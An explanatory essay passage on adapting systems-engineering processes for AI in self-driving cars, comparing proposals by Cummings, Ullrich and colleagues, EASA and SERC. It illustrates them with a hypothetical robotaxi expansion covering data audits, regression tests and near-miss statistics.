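The remaining nine matters concern people. Engineers must work out which new tasks the AI's weaknesses create, whether to give each task to a human, the machine or both, and when a human can make up for those weaknesses. They must also determine which critical decisions need a backup, and whether people can watch for attacks on the system without taking on too much work. The last four matters are time pressure, how much people trust the system, what explanations its actual users need, and when it is worth revealing its reasoning and limits.

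Cummings blames the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe partly on the decision not to alert the safety driver when the software struggled to identify a hazard. An alarm that sounded whenever the software's label for an object changed several times within a second would have given the driver about three seconds' warning instead of 0.2. But if labels changed that often on ordinary drives, the alarm would have sounded constantly and drivers would have learned to ignore it. Engineers would have had to measure how often labels changed before requiring the alarm.

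This approach can only produce requirements for weaknesses that somebody can find in advance, so Cummings also proposes changes to the later stages.

### Auditability, passive vulnerability and AI maintenance

Systems engineers call qualities such as usability and reliability "ilities". These describe how well a system works rather than what it does. Cummings lists 11 new or revised ilities, of which auditability and passive vulnerability are new. Under usability, for example, she would require developers to make the AI's limits very clear to users.

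Auditability means that developers document the data and models behind a system so that others can check them for bias and outdated information. Cummings cites a study of ten major datasets in which 3.4% of the labels were wrong on average, and another study that found that designers make at least ten subjective decisions that could affect a model's quality. Errors do more harm when they cluster. If 3.4% of 100,000 pedestrian labels are wrong, a network may still perform well if the 3,400 errors are scattered, but not if they include every person in a wheelchair. An auditor should therefore check a sample of each kind of pedestrian.

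By 2023, researchers had proposed standard formats for describing datasets and models, but Cummings knew of no organised auditing across companies or agencies. The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle has since given assessors some data requirements to check.

A system has a passive vulnerability if somebody can make it fail by changing its surroundings, without touching its computer. Researchers made a Tesla set its target speed to 85 mph instead of 35 by putting a small piece of tape on a speed-limit sign. In another experiment, four stickers on a stop sign made a vision algorithm classify it as a 45 mph limit. Engineers could test for this by putting tape, stickers and dirt in many positions on a sign and recording the worst result. These tests are useful even if nobody attacks a car, because dirt and graffiti could have similar effects. Engineers could also have the car follow the lower of the limits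 on the sign and the map.

Cummings also wants developers to plan for concept drift, in which the correct response to the same input changes. For example, if a city passes a law that cars must let buses pull out from stops, old training examples may show the wrong behaviour. Engineers often use the term more loosely for changes in the inputs, such as a new model of bus. In both cases, developers need data that match current conditions.

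Cummings proposes a dedicated AI maintenance workforce to keep data current. Its members would curate the data, check the quality of data and models, judge whether old data still apply, and work with testers to trace the effects of any problem. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), she called AI maintenance a major and often overlooked risk. Such a workforce would also help with the "requirements debt" that Swedish engineers described, if it had the authority to delay a release.

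### Testing after release

Cummings wants developers to retest a deployed system whenever its environment changes or they make a "meaningful" change to the software. She leaves the definition of "meaningful" to future work, which is a serious gap because developers need it to know which software changes require retesting.

The number of changed lines of code is a poor measure of whether a change is meaningful, since retraining can alter a network's behaviour without changing any code. Developers could instead call a change meaningful if the new version brakes or steers differently in any recorded scene with a person or another vehicle nearby. Waymo's August 2025 release would have met this definition if the recordings included stopped school buses. Almost every retraining would also meet it, so developers would still have to decide how much testing each change needs.

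Cummings has since made more specific demands in a set of slides on systems engineering and safety-critical AI. She called for formalising systems engineering for AI, "drawing a line" for validation by simulation, and appointing a chief officer for AI risk or safety. She also advised "never" using generative AI in safety-critical systems.

Her 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, is slightly less absolute. It proposes a moratorium until developers can reliably predict hallucinations (outputs a model has made up) and have access to real-world test facilities. The paper is mainly about weapons but extends the argument to any safety-critical system.

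In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (February 2026), Cummings preferred strict testing to an outright ban on AI in weapons. This is compatible with her earlier position, because the paper is about AI in general and she still considered generative AI highly unsuitable. She also argued that no system that learns from data can mature through simulation alone, and asked governments to pay for physical test ranges.

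### Three related proposals

*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) keeps the V-model but adds steps for data. On the left arm, engineers describe the ODD at three levels: where the whole system will operate, what one function must do there, and what the data for that function must contain. The third level is meant to prevent misunderstandings between vehicle engineers and AI specialists, who use different terms and know different things.

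The right arm has five evaluations. Engineers test the system on simulated data, on recorded real data, silently in a real vehicle, on a proving ground and finally in traffic. In silent testing, the software receives live sensor data and makes decisions but does not control the car. After release, engineers monitor the system and return to the ODD description when they find a weakness.

Ullrich and colleagues make the real-world dataset a subset of the simulated one for reasons of safety and cost. This choice is questionable because engineers won't deliberately collect real examples of a condition that nobody thought to simulate, so silent testing is their first good chance to find it. Cummings's emphasis on real-world testing is a useful correction.

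European aviation has a W-shaped process made of two Vs side by side. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), it came out of the agency's 2020 project with the avionics company Daedalean. In the first V, engineers set requirements for the learned component, manage its data, train the model and verify the training. In the second, they install the model on its final hardware, verify it there, and have the data and learning verified independently, as a diagram from EASA (2021) shows. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* places the W next to an ordinary V for parts without AI.

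The second V matters because a model can change when engineers install it. They may round a network's weights to fit it on a small computer, and this could push the network's score for a pedestrian just below the level at which the vehicle brakes.

SERC (2025), the report of a workshop co-hosted by the Systems Engineering Research Center, collects ideas, mostly from defence, rather than proposing a single process. Several speakers wanted testers to search deliberately for failures instead of measuring average accuracy. Erin Lanus of Virginia Tech proposed testing a model once, periodically or continuously, depending on how often it changes. Panelists repeated Cummings's idea of specialist maintenance teams. Another speaker had examined 278 open-source machine-learning projects and found that 76% had no test cases. This suggests that many developers do not follow even the old process, although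 open-source projects are weak evidence about carmakers.

| Stage | Cummings | Ullrich and colleagues | EASA | SERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Find the AI's weaknesses and the tasks they create for people | Turn the ODD into data requirements | Set requirements for the learned component | Define trust requirements early |
| Data | Audit for bias and drift | Simulate first, then collect real data | Verify independently | Manage as part of AI governance |
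| Training | Examine designers' subjective choices | Train on simulated data, adapt to real data | Verify training, then the installed model | Use failures to guide retraining |
| Tests before release | Study how much may be simulated | Five evaluations, ending in traffic | Check component, then system | Search for failures |
| After release | Retest after meaningful changes; maintain data and models | Monitor, withdraw if necessary, repeat | No separate stage in the W | Test once, periodically or continuously |

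Cummings adds the most about people, and Ullrich and colleagues show most clearly how to get from the operational design domain to the data. The W model adds independent checks and moves some verification from the finished system to the data and training. Much of the rest repeats ISO/PAS 8800 or ordinary good practice.

None of the four proposals includes results from a road-vehicle programme. Cummings offers a research agenda, and Ullrich and colleagues call their driving example academic. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA and Daedalean had worked through how an aircraft-detection system could "theoretically" follow the W-shaped process. The SERC workshop included live drone trials, but these tested a safety monitor rather than a whole development process.

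Companies use some parts of these proposals. Ullrich and colleagues describe how Tesla runs new networks in customers' cars without letting them drive, and uses more than 200 triggers to select cases in which a network may be wrong. This is a practical way to find unusual examples, but Tesla has not explained how it decides that a network tested this way is safe enough to drive.

### A robotaxi fleet moves to a new city

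The following example uses imaginary cities and numbers to show how a revised process could work. Suppose a company runs robotaxis in a city with white single-deck buses and wants to expand to a city with dark double-deckers. Many of the double-deckers carry full-length adverts with photographs of people. Drivers in the second city must also let a bus pull out when a sign on its back flashes.

The company's ODD description, "city streets up to 45 mph, day and night, with buses", also fits the new city, so a check of the wording alone might miss the need for new tests. The team therefore rewrites the description at the three levels that Ullrich and colleagues propose. The ODD now lists double-deckers, photographic adverts and the flashing sign. The bus-handling function must detect every bus within 80 metres and give way when the sign flashes. The data must show each type of bus from every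 side, by day and night, with and without adverts, and with the sign on and off.

The company then audits its data. It has 40,000 images of buses, but only 120 show double-deckers, all in daylight and all of the same three vehicles. Staff check 500 labels and find 17 wrong, including several that mark a person in an advert as a pedestrian. Such labels would train the network to brake for adverts, so the team corrects them and searches the rest of the dataset for the same mistake.

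Before retraining, the company runs its existing software silently in human-driven cars in the new city. The software detects most double-deckers, but it mistakes some adverts for pedestrians and ignores the flashing signs. These drives give the team a baseline and may reveal differences between the cities that are missing from the list.

The team must then choose between one network for both cities and a separate network for each. A shared network can learn from all the data, but retraining it could make the cars drive worse in the old city. Separate networks avoid that risk but double the maintenance. The team chooses a shared network and keeps the old images in the training data, so the network is less likely to lose what it had learned. The team trains the network to detect the flashing sign, but writes the duty to give way as an ordinary rule, which is easier to inspect and change.

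To check that retraining has not made anything worse, the team chooses four groups of regression tests:

- all recorded scenes with buses, from both cities
- objects that resemble the buses or their adverts, such as lorries, trams and billboards
- scenes that test the later stages, such as predicting when a bus will pull out
- a random sample of everything else, because retraining can change any behaviour

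A network that has learned to ignore photographs of people might also ignore a real person standing in front of one, so the second group needs a test for this, which is easy to forget. The team stages the scene on a track with a real bus, an advert and a dummy. It also runs the old and new software through all the selected recordings and reviews every scene in which the two versions brake or steer differently.

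For the limited release, the company starts with 20 driverless cars, in daylight and away from the bus station. If each car meets 100 buses a day, the fleet has 2,000 encounters a day and 30,000 in 15 days. If the cars detect every bus, the rule of three puts the rate of missed buses below about one in 10,000, assuming the encounters are independent. The company restarts the count when it extends the service to night-time, because the daytime encounters are weak evidence of how well the cars detect dark buses at night.

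The company also counts near misses with buses, which happened once per 10,000 encounters in the old city. At that rate, 14,000 encounters a week in the new city would produce an average of 1.4 near misses a week, but the number would vary by chance. The team has to decide how many near misses in one week should lead to a review.

| Near misses that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Chance of an alarm in a week if the true rate has tripled |
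|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 17% | 79% |
| 4 or more | 5% | 60% |
| 5 or more | 1% | 41% |

With a threshold of four, the team would get a false alarm about every 19 weeks and would have an 84% chance of noticing a tripled rate within two weeks. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small fleet. But a weekly count is too slow for the most dangerous faults, so the team should stop the service after a single case of a car driving towards a person in front of an advert.

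A company can often deal with a bad release by restoring the previous one. This would work in the old city but not in the new one, because the previous software does not respond to flashing signs. There, the company can avoid bus routes, bring back safety drivers or stop driving. It should decide beforehand which events lead to which step, and give the decision to somebody who is not responsible for the expansion. Ullrich and colleagues propose withdrawing approval and restarting the process after discovering an unknown condition with potentially catastrophic consequences.

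They also explain how to trace a data problem to the step that caused it. Suppose a car brakes for an illuminated advert at night. If the data plan included illuminated adverts, the team failed to collect suitable images. If the data-level ODD mentioned them but the plan did not, the plan was incomplete. If neither did, the team has to revise the ODD description and every step that depends on it. Tracing the problem is more useful than adding a few pictures of illuminated adverts and retraining, because the plan may have left out other things too.

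### Objections and replies

Ullrich and colleagues concede that their process does not by itself ensure safety. In the example, the team could have completed all its documents without thinking of a person in front of an advert. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that testing alone is not enough to justify confidence in a system that poses significant risks.

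Supporters can reply that a process makes some omissions easier to notice, and that developers can combine it with safeguards that work when the AI is wrong. In the drone trials at the SERC workshop, a large language model controlled the aircraft while a separate monitor watched for violations, such as leaving the permitted area, and intervened. This answers only part of the objection, because a drone's permitted area is easy to specify, while a monitor that prevents a car from hitting a cyclist first has to detect the cyclist. Nobody has shown how much a revised process would reduce crashes, and measuring the effect would be hard while most companies do not publish their mileage.

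A more troubling objection is that delay could lead to more injuries. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If 200 cars that each drive 100 miles a day start three months late, they miss 1.8 million miles of driving, which could lead to five or six additional injury crashes. Most would be minor, since the same calculation gives about 0.4 crashes with a serious injury or death.

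This estimate assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one, and that the cars are as safe in the new city as in the old ones. The tests are supposed to check the second assumption. A company without Waymo's record has an even weaker case for hurrying. One terrible crash can also end a programme, as happened at Uber and Cruise, and with it the chance to save lives later. But the objection is still a reason to avoid testing that takes months and finds little. Cummings herself accepted in 2021 that demanding perfection could limit the benefits of AI.

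Her position paper also points out that military drones spent 30 years in development before their first deployment, while self-driving cars reached limited commercial service after about ten. Waymo's record suggests that at least one company did not need 30 years. It is not known how many dangerous faults an additional month of testing finds, so nobody can say when further delay does more harm than good.

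Developers who release software every few weeks object that they cannot repeat all their tests each time. They may be able to reuse some earlier evidence. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the old one succeeded. If $p_\text{old}$ is the old failure rate and $d$ is the share of situations in which only the new version fails, then

$$p_\text{new} \leq p_\text{old} + d.$$

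If the team replays $n$ independent, representative scenes and finds no new failure, $d$ is below about $3/n$ by the rule of three. The team would need about three million scenes to show that $d$ is below one in a million. A large fleet could record that many, and a computer could replay them for each release. Developers could then reserve track tests for scenes in which the two versions behave differently, and repeat the full set of tests periodically, as Lanus's schedule would allow.

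Replaying recorded driving works well for ordinary situations, but replays become less reliable when the new version takes a different path, and the calculation depends on how closely the recordings match future driving. Nobody has a practical way to revalidate every release for rare, severe failures, and the lack of a definition of a meaningful change makes the problem worse.

The proposed ban on generative AI is the hardest of Cummings's recommendations to apply. She writes in her position paper that self-driving cars do not contain generative AI, "at least for now", but NVIDIA's Alpamayo model generates a written explanation and then a path, which seems to fit her definition. Waymo's design is harder to classify because its decoder generates paths but a separate layer checks them. Her own reasoning makes the boundary less clear. In IEEE Spectrum, she wrote that the AI in vehicles works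 on the same principles as ChatGPT, and she also calls phantom braking a "hallucination". If developers had to predict every false detection before using a neural network, they would have to remove ordinary perception networks as well.

Some of her evidence is also out of date. Her claims about weak planning, spatial reasoning and mathematics rely heavily on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023. In September 2026 she told Physics Today that a language model gives a different answer when a question is repeated. That usually happens because the software picks at random among likely words, which engineers can turn off. The model would then repeat its answer, but the answer could still be wrong, so her concern about unpredictable errors remains.

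A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Regulators could forbid a generative model from controlling a car unless an independent system checks each path it plans, and require the developer to measure how often that system accepts a dangerous path. Developers could still use generative models to produce test scenes, where a mistake does not directly endanger anyone. Cummings would probably object that the checking system may itself contain a neural network with blind spots, and designers do not yet have a complete answer.
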